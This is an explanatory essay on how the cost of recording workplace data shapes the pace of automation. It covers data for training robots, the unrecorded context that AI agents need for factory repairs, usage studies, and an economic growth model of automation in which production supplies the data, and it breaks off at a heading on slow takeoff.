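Factory and household robots could collect data the way cars do, once they are useful enough for customers to buy. Cars were useful long before anyone could automate them, because people could drive them. People rarely steer a humanoid robot around a warehouse except to collect data, because doing the job by hand is easier. Cameras on sewing workers are more like cars, since they collect data during work the factory needs done anyway, but they do not record robot commands.

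### Whether each site will need its own data

If skills transfer well enough between tasks and places, a robot might arrive at the bracket factory already able to do the work. Toyota Research Institute found that a model with broad earlier training needed only a third to a fifth as much data for a new task as a model trained from scratch. Nie and colleagues avoid retraining by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra watch a few demonstrations, write down reusable steps, and carry them out through the robot's existing software. The system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and in 92.4% on a version that changes conditions such as lighting and camera position. Without demonstrations, it could still complete some tasks, but not reliably enough for Nie and colleagues to keep what it had learned.

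Other studies show that site-specific data can be cheap to collect. In *HumanEgo* (2026), half an hour of human video led to 95% success, compared with 65% for half an hour of teleoperation, and the paper advises against paying for teleoperation. *EgoLoAF* (2026) found almost no difference for a humanoid robot, which scored 73.1 with human video and 74.4 with teleoperation. The people in these videos did the same tasks the robot would later do, so a factory would still have to film its own tasks. The advice to skip robot data may not apply to every system. DexWild did worse with five parts human data to one part robot data than with two to one, and UniDex, another system for robot hands, rarely succeeded without robot data.

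Small changes at a site can also make a policy that worked before fail much more often. When Zhang and colleagues covered the table with a new cloth and changed the colour of the room light, the teleoperation-trained policies fell from 84 successes in 100 to 46, while those trained on DataFarm's output fell only from 93 to 87. Neither set of training data included that cloth or light, but DataFarm's included many other surfaces and kinds of lighting. So varied data from elsewhere can make up for not having data from the site, at least when the difference is in how things look. Changing the colours in a video does not prepare a robot for physical differences, such as the way a bowed sheet of steel bends and slips in the gripper.

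Where 100 demonstrations are enough to teach a robot a task, their price should not stop a factory from automating. They cost about $106 with DataFarm and $286 by teleoperation in North America. Even at the higher price, demonstrations for 50 tasks would cost $14,300, less than one two-armed robot. But a robot that succeeds 93% of the time and handles one bracket a minute fails about four times an hour. Someone has to stay nearby to deal with the failures, which removes much of the saving from automation.

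The factory also needs data to test the robot. As with the crack-detection system, confirming a failure rate below 1% requires about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, three times the number of demonstrations used to train the robot. At one bracket a minute, this takes five hours, and the factory may have to repeat the test whenever it changes the bracket, the gripper or the software.

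## AI agents at work: supplying the information a firm never wrote down

When a press or a robot at the bracket factory breaks down, somebody has to decide who will repair it and when. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps using other software. It could make that decision if it had the right context, meaning information about this factory and this job. Some of that context is in the factory's records, and the rest is on the shop floor or in somebody's head.

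### Where an agent gets its information

A general-purpose model already knows how presses work, but it knows nothing about Press 4. It can find out in several ways.

- Connections to software. The agent sends a query to the stock system or to a machine and reads the reply. Many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), each section of an experimental factory has an MCP server that turns an agent's requests into commands for the machines.
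- Retrieved documents. A search program finds relevant passages in manuals and reports and adds them to what the model reads. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- Instructions. Engineers write down what the agent should always know, such as "never stop Press 2 during a hospital order".
- Memory. The agent saves notes from earlier jobs and reads them again later.
- Questions to staff. The agent sends someone a message and waits.

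In 2025, people still chose most of this information in advance. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial and interviewed 20 teams in depth. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had laid out the agent's steps beforehand, sometimes specifying what to look up at each one. About half of the surveyed agents had standing instructions of under 500 tokens (roughly 375 words), though some had more than 10,000.

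Retrieval works best when one document contains the whole answer. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about agents for software engineering. At one company with safety-critical products, ordinary retrieval could answer direct questions about well-organised documents but failed on questions that involved requirements, regulations and code together. Linking the documents in a graph helped, but staff still had to define in advance what each graph would cover. Another company had to put a lot of work into keeping its search index up to date as its code changed.

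A factory would have a similar problem if the manual for a press described the original motor and a 2019 email described its replacement. An agent that found only the manual would order the wrong part.

### One repair, fact by fact

*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes an agent that combines live data with information about equipment to rank repair jobs, suggest likely failures and recommend maintenance. Suppose the bracket factory uses a similar agent, and Press 4 starts to vibrate. The table lists the information the agent would need to schedule the repair well.

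| Fact | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Press 4 vibrates more than it did last month | Sensor database |
| A worn bearing can cause this, and takes three hours to replace | Manual |
| Which orders need Press 4 this week | Production plan |
| There should be one spare bearing in stock | Stock records |
| Which technicians are working on Tuesday | Staff rota |
| The spare bearing is actually on the shelf | In no system |
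| Only one technician knows how to free the guard, which sticks | In no system |
| Pallets are blocking the back of the press | In no system |
| The customer would accept the brackets two days late | In no system |
| The noise began just after someone changed the oil | In no system |

The agent could use only the recorded facts and produce a plan that looks sensible but sends the wrong technician to fit a bearing that isn't there, on a press that nobody can reach. The last fact might mean that the bearing is fine and the oil is wrong.

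The agent could ask staff about most of these things. If it asks four people one question each, and each answer takes three minutes including the interruption, a repair takes up 12 minutes of staff time. With 200 repairs a year, that is 40 hours. If someone instead spent half an hour every working day keeping the same facts up to date for every machine, it would take about 125 hours a year. Asking therefore takes less time unless the factory does more than two or three repairs a day.

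Asking works less well for the oil, because the agent has no particular reason to suspect it. It could ask the operator whether anything had changed recently, but the operator might not think the oil worth mentioning. The engineers in von Hippel's study of circuit-board machines had the same difficulty and solved it by going to look for themselves.

Only some answers are worth storing. The agent should save a note about the guard, which may stick for months, but not about the pallets, which may be gone in an hour. Abubakar recommends that workers record fast-changing facts as they work, by scanning a tool when they pick it up, photographing damage, or using a voice command when both hands are full. If the storekeeper scanned every bearing that left the shelf, the agent would have one less question to ask.

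### What business use of Claude suggests

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that a lack of context limits what businesses do with AI. It analyses one million requests that customers' software sent to Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025, matched to about 2,050 work tasks. For each task, it compares the average length of the input, including any files, with the average length of Claude's output. Customers pay for both, so they have a reason to send no more than the task requires.

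The relationship they found was

$$\text{output length}\propto(\text{input length})^{0.38}$$

so a task with 1% more input had about 0.38% more output. Twice as much input went with about 30% more output, and the average output doubled only when the input was about six times as long. Appel and colleagues treat long outputs as a sign of complex work. They infer that complex uses may depend more on access to information than on the model's abilities, and that "costly data modernization" may hold some firms back. A company that wants Claude to reorganise its code usually has all of the code in one place. If it wants a sales strategy for an important customer, much of what matters is in the heads of its sales staff.

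The price of using Claude seemed to have little effect on how much it was used. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use, which implies that a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. Without adjusting for differences between tasks, more expensive tasks were more common.

These results fit the idea that context is a bottleneck, but they are weak evidence for it. The length of an answer is a poor measure of its value, especially in physical work. After reading the manual, the production plan and six months of vibration data, the repair agent might return only "Tuesday, 6 a.m., three hours". Input and output length can also rise together simply because a longer document takes more text to send and more text to rewrite. Input length accounts for only 29% of the variation in output length. The data also omit the firms that matter most to the argument, those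 that never tried a task because they couldn't supply the information.

The finding about price has a similar weakness. Some tasks cost more than others mostly because they involve more text, so the study compares long tasks with short ones rather than the same task at two prices. It also leaves out what customers spend preparing their data, which could easily exceed what they pay for the model.

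The study covers the customers of one AI company, and 44% of the requests involved computing or mathematics. It therefore provides little evidence about warehouses or building sites.

Later editions of the index focused mainly on other questions, so the 0.38 figure applies to the models and customers of August 2025. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that office and administrative tasks had grown to 13% of these automated requests, from about 10% the previous August. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for task type and model. They may have learned what information Claude needs, although people who had little success would also have been more likely to quit.

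The June edition, by Anthropic (2026), has the most direct evidence on context, from a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers concerned judgement and awareness of the situation. These are opinions from people with an interest in being hard to replace, and few of them worked in transport, construction or food preparation.

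### Agents and AI-built tools in physical work

Detailed accounts of working agents are hard to get because, as Pan and colleagues found, successful deployments are scarce and companies usually keep the details private. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields in their survey. For factories, some of the best evidence comes from researchers' test systems, which are easier to measure than a working plant but much tidier.

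Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) ("Anthropic reveals a surreal record of AI shaking up the workplace") describes some of the people in the study, including two workers who built useful tools with little preparation. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used Claude to build a program that monitors filtration rates, and learned only from Claude that it was written in Python. A former airport operations manager built software that tracks vehicles.

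Neither of them needed a consultant to find out how the work was done. An inspector already knows from years at the plant which readings matter and when to distrust them. The cost of capturing that knowledge was low because the person who had it was also instructing Claude. Both tools are ordinary programs that display information, though, and neither makes decisions. Someone also has to maintain them after the plant changes a sensor or the inspector leaves. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard in the same way but dropped the idea after working out the cost.

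*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* offers a rare measurement of how missing data affects an agent, using an experimental factory. A single agent running the whole factory solved 93% of its tasks when it had live data on the state of the machines. Without that data it solved 88%, because it had trouble telling real faults from its own wrong guesses about what the machines were doing. Of the 12 failures per 100 tasks without live data, about seven would therefore have happened even with it.

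The example of that factory may understate the value of data. Its designers gave software control of every machine, so almost everything relevant was available in digital form or easy to infer. An agent in the bracket factory would have to guess much more, because guards stick and pallets are misplaced there.

*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) tested six agents on decisions about welding metal parts. The agents had to judge whether a surface was in good enough condition for a strong joint, and whether the welding tool was worn. The researchers had built and validated the monitoring models in earlier work and gave them to the agents as tools, so most of the data preparation was already done. They could calculate the right decision from the monitoring models' results, which let them separate an agent's mistakes from a model's. An agent could be wrong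 even when every monitoring model it called was right. For example, it might correctly read that the welding tool had passed its wear limit and still recommend another shift, a mistake that more sensors would not prevent.

Testing an agent in a real plant can take longer than building it. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes an agent that finds past cases in which a machine's signals developed in a similar way. The agent could start by looking up information for analysts, and later diagnose faults on request and check alarms. Eventually it could write maintenance reports by itself for simple, repetitive problems such as broken cables and sensors. According to the paper, that last step would be acceptable only after field tests in which analysts check the reports.

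The main obstacle to such a test might be the wait for enough faults, rather than the analysts' time. As in the tests of crack detection and robots, the analysts would need about 300 correct reports in a row to confirm an error rate below 1%. Checking 300 reports at five minutes each would take only 25 hours, but if the plant has three such faults a week, collecting that many cases would take nearly two years.

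Pan and colleagues describe a comparable problem in office work. One team built an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The team spent months collecting and labelling cases to test the agent because no public data existed. Once the agent was in use, the team learned of some mistakes only when a patient's approval came late or someone lost money. A factory would face a similar delay if it learned of a bad repair only when the press failed again.

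### Engineers sent by AI companies

Few inspectors can build a tool alone, and most projects need somebody to connect the model to the firm's systems and find out how the work is really done. AI companies increasingly send their own staff, called "forward-deployed engineers", to do this. eWeek's *Why Forward-Deployed Engineers Are in High Demand* (2025) traces the job title to Palantir. By November 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere were all expanding their teams of these engineers.

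The investments became much larger in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It also agreed to buy the consultancy Tomoro, whose customers include the supermarket chain Tesco. The purchase would add about 150 engineers and other specialists. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026) counts roughly $9 billion that four technology companies committed to such work between May and July, including a $1.5 billion venture by Anthropic and several investment firms.

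A typical OpenAI project starts with a study of where AI would be most valuable to the customer. Managers and staff then help choose a few processes to work on. Engineers build and test the systems inside the customer's organisation, and connect the models to its data, tools and controls.

The supply of engineers could limit how fast this spreads. Suppose each project takes four people six months. The 150 people from Tomoro could then complete 75 projects a year. They would need about 27 years to do one for each of the more than 2,000 businesses backed by OpenAI's partners in the venture. The real pace should be faster, because OpenAI plans to buy more firms and its engineers can reuse some of their work. AI also writes much of the code now, which leaves the engineers more time for meetings and site visits.

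The $9 billion reflects more than the cost of missing data. OpenAI describes redesigning the customer's work as part of the job, and the companies interviewed for Anthropic's study said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. AI companies also have a commercial reason to place engineers with customers, because a customer whose systems depend on one company's models is less likely to switch.

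### Whether agents can find things out for themselves

Agents can now do some of what these engineers do. An agent with access to a firm's files can search them, notice that two systems hold conflicting data and write a query to find out why. Anthropic's June figures suggest that access to files reduces how much people have to explain. When people wrote a blog post or article with Claude in an ordinary chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds of messages. In Claude Code, a version that works directly with the files on a computer, the median session had a single human prompt. Better access to files is only one possible explanation, because different people use the two products and some may be more willing to delegate.

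An agent can't find unrecorded pallets behind Press 4 by searching files. It has to use a camera or ask a person, and people have limited time to answer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

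Some of those agents were probably waiting for approval, not information. The people answering them are also desk workers at an AI company, who can reply to a message in seconds. A technician working inside a press might take an hour. If the repair agent asks its four questions one at a time and waits an hour for each answer, it loses half a day. Sending all four at once would cut the wait to an hour.

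People also have to be willing to answer. Workers may hold back what they know if they expect it to help replace them, and they may also hide how much AI helps them. Huxiu reports that one executive found employees concealing that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Among the uses of AI that had a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and only 7% directly benefited employees. If a worker secretly automates half of a job, the firm's description of the job will be wrong, and an agent that relies on it will make mistakes.

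### Why agents fail

Agent builders complain most about reliability. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Interviewees said mistakes became more common as tasks grew more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Old systems with their own security rules also limited what some agents could do.

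The builders mostly responded by restricting their agents. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some could read data but not change anything, and others had only the access rights of the employee using them.

Such restrictions can keep useful information from an agent. If the repair agent can't access the sales team's messages, it can't take into account that the customer would accept a late delivery, even though somebody has written it down. Some companies in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study would not let confidential data leave their premises, so they had to use smaller, less capable models, which made their agents less reliable.

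Checking an agent's work also depends on context. One participant told Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues that comparing agents with developers was unfair because "the agents do not have all the information". But the researchers found that more information would not be enough, because someone still had to confirm that the result was what the company wanted. Software tests can catch some errors in code, but a supervisor reading a repair plan at a desk has no such test and can't see the pallets any better than the agent can.

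How much checking an agent needs depends on how well it can identify answers that might be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's answers and only 29.6% of the second's. That is 96 extra reviews per 1,000 cases. If each review required a ten-minute walk to a machine, the first system would take 16 more hours of staff time.

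Firms may keep a person involved for accountability, however good an agent's information is. In the software engineering study, one safety-regulated company required two people to review code. Another used agents to assess risks but left the final evaluation to a human, because the agents' behaviour varied too much for the company to document their limits. Giving agents complete records would not change either rule, though a long history of correct decisions might.

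This evidence points more to reliability than to missing data, but it probably understates the role of data. Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached a trial or regular use, and a firm without usable records may never get that far. Most of the agents they studied also worked in offices, where the work itself produces records.

As models improve, missing information is likely to account for a larger share of failures. In the experimental factory without live data, it explained about 40% of them. If a better model made half as many other mistakes and the factory still had no live data, that share would rise to about 60%. But a better model might also guess the state of the machines more accurately, if it has enough clues.

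## A growth model in which production supplies the data

Every repair at the bracket factory could become an example that helps an AI system handle the next one. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build a model of a whole economy on this idea. Doing a task produces data about it, the data make machines better at the task, and better machines then do more of it. The model is useful for working out what this loop depends on, but it can't give dates for automation because its numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real economy.

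### How the loop works

The economy makes one final product by combining many tasks, numbered along a line from 0 to 1. Total output is

$$Y=\left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is how much of task *i* gets done. The number *σ* measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper compared with another, producers use *σ*% more of it compared with the other. Economists call tasks complements if *σ* is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Stamping and drilling a bracket are complements, because extra stamped sheets are of little use until someone drills them.

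Either people or capital (robots, computers and other machines) can do each task:

$$y_i=\psi^L\,l_i+\psi_i\,k_i$$

Here *l<sub>i</sub>* and *k<sub>i</sub>* are the amounts of labour and capital that go into the task. People are equally productive at every task, at a level *ψ<sup>L</sup>* that never changes. Capital's productivity, *ψ<sub>i</sub>*, depends on data:

$$\psi_i=f_i\,A_i^{\,\eta}$$

- *A<sub>i</sub>* is the effective data for the task, meaning all the data that help machines do it.
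- *η*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to data diminish. If it is 0.5, four times as much data doubles productivity.
- *f<sub>i</sub>* is how much machines get out of the data for this particular task. It might be high for work that is easy to film and check, and low for a long job that gives no sign of success until the end.

Data build up as the task gets done:

$$D_i(t)=D_i(0)+\int_0^t y_i(s)\,ds$$

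In the simplest version, machines learn each task only from data on that task, so *A<sub>i</sub>* equals *D<sub>i</sub>*. Work by people adds to *D<sub>i</sub>* just as work by machines does. Workers therefore supply the data that later make machines cheaper than human labor.

Producers use capital for a task when the rental price of capital divided by *ψ<sub>i</sub>* is lower than the wage divided by *ψ<sup>L</sup>*. People may still do a task that a machine could do, because the same capital earns more elsewhere.

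Some evidence supports the way data enter the model. *Physical AI* cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robots' performance generally improved as a power of the amount of data. *The Curse of Precision* found that failure rates fell in the same way on three simulated tasks. But output need not rise in proportion as failures fall. Halving a robot's failure rate from 2% to 1% yields only about 1% more good brackets. Farboodi and colleagues get their formula by treating productivity as the inverse of a model's error, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption.

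*Choose What to Manipulate* found that a curve that levels off described robots' success better than one that rises forever, since success can't exceed 100%. Farboodi and colleagues let productivity grow without limit because automation depends on the cost of a task, which would also keep falling if capital became more plentiful. That partly answers the objection, but cheaper capital would not favour well-recorded tasks over others the way data do.

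### When machines end up doing everything

If *σ* is at most 1/*η*, machines' share of tasks approaches 100%. Since *η* is below 1, this condition covers all complements and some substitutes.

To see why, suppose that tasks are complements and that automation stopped permanently at 80% of them. Machines would keep improving at those tasks and would eventually produce so much that the remaining 20% limited total output. Capital would keep getting cheaper relative to labour. People doing the remaining tasks would also keep producing data, so machines would improve at those tasks too. Eventually a machine would do one of them for less than a person, so automation can't have stopped at 80%.

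When tasks are mild substitutes, capital flows towards the tasks it already does well. But extra data in those tasks bring diminishing returns, so their productivity lead over other tasks stays limited and machines eventually undercut people in every task.

Tasks still end up with different amounts of data. Take two tasks at the bracket factory, stamping and flattening, and suppose that *f* is twice as high for stamping. Let *σ* and *η* both be 0.5, and let *x* be the amount of stamping data divided by the amount of flattening data. In the long run *x* must equal the ratio of the two outputs, because data are just accumulated output. The ratio of outputs equals the ratio of productivities to the power *σ*, so

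$$x=\left(2\,x^{0.5}\right)^{0.5}=2^{0.5}\,x^{0.25}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=2^{2/3}\approx1.59$$

Stamping ends up with about 1.59 times as much data as flattening, and capital is about 2.5 times as productive in stamping. Flattening still gets 1.59 times as much capital as stamping, because producers need similar amounts of the two tasks and have to make up for capital's lower productivity in flattening.

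For any two tasks, the long-run ratio is

$$\frac{D_i}{D_j}\rightarrow\left(\frac{f_i}{f_j}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma\eta}}$$

The table keeps *η* at 0.5 and *f* twice as high for stamping, and assumes that stamping starts with at least as much data.

| *σ* | Stamping data divided by flattening data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 64 |
| 2 or more | Grows without limit |

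### When people keep some tasks

When *σ* is above 1/*η*, the loop can split the economy permanently. Capital goes to the data-rich tasks, which then produce more data and attract more capital. Automation can also reverse. In a simulation with *η* at 0.2 and *σ* at 5.5, people took back some tasks from machines because the capital was worth more in the data-rich tasks.

The proof of a lasting split also requires tasks to differ enough in *f*. In this example, *f* for the tasks least suited to machines must be below about 82% of the average for the tasks ranked ahead of them.

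Such easy substitution seems unlikely for most physical work. With *η* at 0.2, if a task became 1% cheaper, its use would have to rise by more than 5% relative to other tasks. But drilling is still necessary however cheap stamping becomes. In a related growth model, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that *σ* is below 1. A split is easier to imagine between rival ways of doing the same job, such as stamping a bracket and printing it in metal.

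More productive machines raise wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but automation also holds wages down by crowding people into fewer tasks. If machines eventually do almost everything, these effects cancel out and wages stop growing. If automation stops partway, so does the crowding, and wages keep rising. Complementarity therefore protects wages at any given level of technology but hurts them in the long run, because it directs capital and data towards the tasks that people still do.

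### How quickly people's share falls

Full automation in the long run could be very far off. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power of time:

$$1-\gamma_t\;\propto\;t^{-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}$$

where *γ<sub>t</sub>* is the share that machines do at time *t*. Suppose *η* is 0.5. Output of each task, and so the flow of new data, grows with the square root of the data that already exist. The stock of data then grows with the square of time and machines' productivity grows in proportion to time. People's share shrinks as productivity rises, so it halves whenever the elapsed time doubles.

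With stronger diminishing returns, the wait is much longer. The last row of the table uses the exponent that Thompson and colleagues estimated for image recognition and treats productivity as the inverse of the error. The starting point of 10% after 20 years is invented.

| *η* | Gain in productivity from doubling the data | If people's share is 10% after 20 years, it reaches 5% after |
|---|---|---|
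| 0.5 | 41% | 40 years |
| 0.2 | 15% | 320 years |
| 0.123 | 9% | About 2,800 years |

These waits apply only to the last stretch of automation. Early on, the economy's initial data matter more than new data, and automation advances at a roughly steady pace. In one simulation, where every task began with a large stock of data, progress slowed noticeably only after machines were doing about 95% of tasks. A power law is therefore compatible with very fast early automation.

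### Data that help with other tasks

A data spillover is the benefit that data from one task bring to performance on another. The model includes spillovers by replacing a task's own data with a weighted sum:

$$A_i=\int_0^1 W(i,j)\,D_j\,dj$$

The weight *W(i, j)* is how much a unit of data on task *j* helps with task *i*. It might be high between similar tasks, or between all tasks within one industry. Data on some tasks, such as mathematical reasoning, might help with almost every other task.

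Farboodi and colleagues prove that spillovers lead to full automation at any *σ*, provided that every task can learn from every other, either directly or through a chain that is not too long or too weak. To see why, suppose there are two tasks, stamping and flattening, and each learns a tenth as much from the other's data as from its own. If stamping has 1,000 units of data and flattening has one, their effective data are 1,000.1 and 101. However much data stamping gains, its effective data can never be more than ten times those of flattening, so its lead in productivity is limited too.

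In simulations with complements, stronger spillovers gave automation a one-time boost but did not change its long-run pace. Spreading spillovers of the same strength over a wider range of tasks made little difference, because data were already fairly balanced. With strong substitutes, spillovers turned a decline in automation into a rise.

Toyota Research Institute found that a broadly trained model needs less data for a new task, which is evidence of spillovers between robot tasks. *Physical AI* adds that this advantage grows when conditions differ from those in training. It is less clear how much a robot that flattens steel would benefit from data on office work.

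The weighted sum also assumes that enough of one kind of data can replace another. Farboodi and colleagues sketch an alternative in which a task needs several kinds together. In the extreme case, the scarcest kind limits progress on the task, however much there is of the others. If a robot must know both how to grip a sheet and how to tell whether it is flat, a million more recordings of gripping might not help.

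### A core that goes first

Even when weak spillovers lead to full automation, it can take a long time to reach most of the economy. Farboodi and colleagues study this delay by dividing tasks into a core, which starts with more data and a higher *f*, and a periphery. They suggest software as an example of a core. Much physical work would probably belong to the periphery because it leaves fewer records.

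At first, machines do only core tasks. They start on the periphery when their productivity there, *ψ<sub>P</sub>*, has risen enough that

$$\psi_P^{\,\sigma}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{L}{K}\cdot\psi_C^{\,\sigma-1}$$

where *α* is the core's share of tasks, *L* and *K* are the economy's total labour and capital, and *ψ<sub>C</sub>* is capital's productivity in the core. The formula sets people's productivity to 1.

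The periphery waits longer if little of the core's data helps it. Farboodi and colleagues note that better use of data within the core can also lengthen the wait, because a more productive core draws capital away from other sectors. But their formula implies that this can happen only if the core and periphery are substitutes. If *σ* is 2, doubling the core's productivity raises the threshold for the periphery by 41%. If *σ* is 0.5, doubling it halves the threshold, because cheap software makes physical work the bottleneck and capital moves there. The second case seems more realistic for an economy that needs both software and steel brackets.

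### Growth once capital can accumulate

All these results assume a fixed amount of capital. If people instead invest part of what the economy produces in more machines, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. The proof treats all tasks as identical and leaves out spillovers, which would only add to growth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a general test for feedback loops that helps to explain this. A loop speeds up by itself if 1% more of whatever is accumulating raises the rate at which it accumulates by more than 1%. With fixed capital and *η* at 0.5, 1% more data raises the flow of new data by only 0.5%, so growth slows down. When capital grows in step with data, 1% more of both raises the flow by 1.5%:

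$$\frac{dD}{dt}\;\propto\;D^{\,1+\eta}$$

The growth rate of data then doubles each time the stock quadruples. If one quadrupling takes ten years, the next takes five and the one after that two and a half, so infinitely many fit into 20 years. In a real economy, something outside the model, such as energy or raw materials, would become scarce first. But the result does show that automation is slow in the fixed-capital case only because capital stays fixed.

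Cunningham and colleagues model a similar loop, in which economic growth generates data that improve AI. They expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the one in which AI speeds up AI research. They also cite disagreement about whether data will be a bottleneck, since better algorithms may learn more from the same data.

### What changes when recording costs money

Nobody in Farboodi and colleagues' model pays for a sensor, cleans a database or asks a worker for permission. Data are a free by-product that every producer can use at once. The difficulty of capture can enter through *f*, which they say can also stand for how quickly a task yields data per unit of output. It can also enter through a start-up threshold that they describe in a footnote:

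$$\psi_i=\max\{0,\;f_i\,A_i^{\,\eta}-C_i\}$$

Capital is useless for the task until effective data reach (*C<sub>i</sub>*/*f<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>1/*η*</sup>, where *C<sub>i</sub>* is a constant for each task. With *η* at 0.5, halving *f* quadruples the data machines need before they can start. Until then, people have to supply the data, through ordinary work or by making recordings for the purpose. Farboodi and colleagues think this may be only a "cold start" problem, which purpose-made data and better workplace surveillance will solve. Meta's experience with recording its office staff suggests that surveillance can run into problems even where the technology works.

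Partial recording is easy to add to the model. Suppose only a tenth of production leaves usable data, so that

$$D_i(t)=D_i(0)+0.1\int_0^t y_i(s)\,ds$$

If this applies to every task and capital is fixed, the economy goes through the same stages of automation, but each takes exactly ten times as long, because output at any moment depends only on the data, capital and labour available. A level of automation that would have taken 20 years to reach takes 200. Machines still eventually do every task if *σ* is low enough.

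The penalty is smaller when capital can grow, because investing in more machines partly makes up for poorer data. Late in the explosive phase, with *η* at 0.5, an economy that recorded a tenth of its production would grow a little less than half as fast as a fully recorded one with the same output.

Uneven recording has a different effect. Suppose stamping and flattening have the same *f*, but the factory records all of its stamping and a tenth of its flattening. With *σ* and *η* at 0.5 again, the ratio of data becomes

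$$x=10\left(x^{0.5}\right)^{0.5}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=10^{4/3}\approx21.5$$

Flattening would use more than twice as much capital as stamping but produce less than half as much output. A badly recorded task can therefore use a lot of equipment even after machines have taken it over.

Before that, the start-up threshold could matter more. If a robot needs 10,000 recorded examples and the operator flattens 2,000 sheets a year, collecting the examples takes five years if every sheet is recorded and 50 years if only a tenth are. If twenty such factories pooled their recordings, it would take three months or two and a half years, respectively.

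The model can't explain who would pay to record the other nine-tenths, because each producer is tiny and shares its data with everyone for free, so none would spend anything on capture. Farboodi and colleagues find that markets misallocate capital even when data are free, because producers ignore the value of their data to others. When *σ* is below 1/*η*, a planner would at first put more capital into data-poor tasks, accepting lower output for a while to ease the bottleneck sooner. They prove this only for a simplified economy with two groups of tasks and no workers. Similar reasoning would support subsidies for recording neglected kinds of work.

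Data in the model also never go out of date, on the grounds that a system that has learned a task can always do it. That is reasonable for gripping a sheet of steel, but not for a supermarket's stock records, which soon become inaccurate without fresh counts. If a fixed share of data became useless every year and capital were fixed, the stock of data would stop growing once new data only replaced the losses, and people would keep some tasks permanently.

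New tasks would have a similar effect, because machines start with no data on them. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people would keep an advantage if new tasks appeared quickly and resembled old ones only slightly. If data on old tasks were highly useful for new ones, machines could take over new tasks soon after they appeared.

In the model, the millionth identical bracket adds as much to *D<sub>i</sub>* as the first bracket of a new design, although robots usually learn more from variety. Robots in a factory that makes a single bracket design all year would therefore learn less than the factory's output implies.

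*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) presents an earlier kind of model that covers more of these costs. In it, firms own their data, can buy and sell them, and use them to predict things such as demand. Old data lose value as conditions change. To use more data, a firm has to pay for new computer systems, staff with different skills and time for managers to learn. Small firms can get stuck because they produce too little to collect much data and have too little data to produce well.

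That model also fixes the amount of data a firm gets from each unit of output. But Farboodi and Veldkamp note that if firms could pay to raise it, large firms would gain the most, because they have more transactions to record. Small plants, for which sensors are already harder to justify, would then fall further behind as the large ones learned.

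## What capture costs imply for the speed of takeoff

When a small plant falls behind on data, the economy loses little if a better-equipped rival takes over its customers. High capture costs at many firms therefore don't prove that AI will transform the economy slowly. People also use "takeoff speed" for several things, and capture costs don't slow all of them equally.

| Speed | What it measures | Where capture costs could slow it |
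|---|---|---|
| AI capability | How quickly the best systems improve | Mainly in robotics and other skills that need practice in the physical world |
| Use in existing firms | How quickly firms put those systems to work | At every site with poor records |
| Physical output | How quickly the economy makes, moves, grows and builds more | Wherever poorly recorded work holds up everything else |

The best AI models could become ten times more capable while the foreman at the bracket factory still hands out paper work orders. The factory could also let AI schedule every press and still not make more brackets, because the mill that supplies its steel is already at full capacity.

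### The case for a slow takeoff

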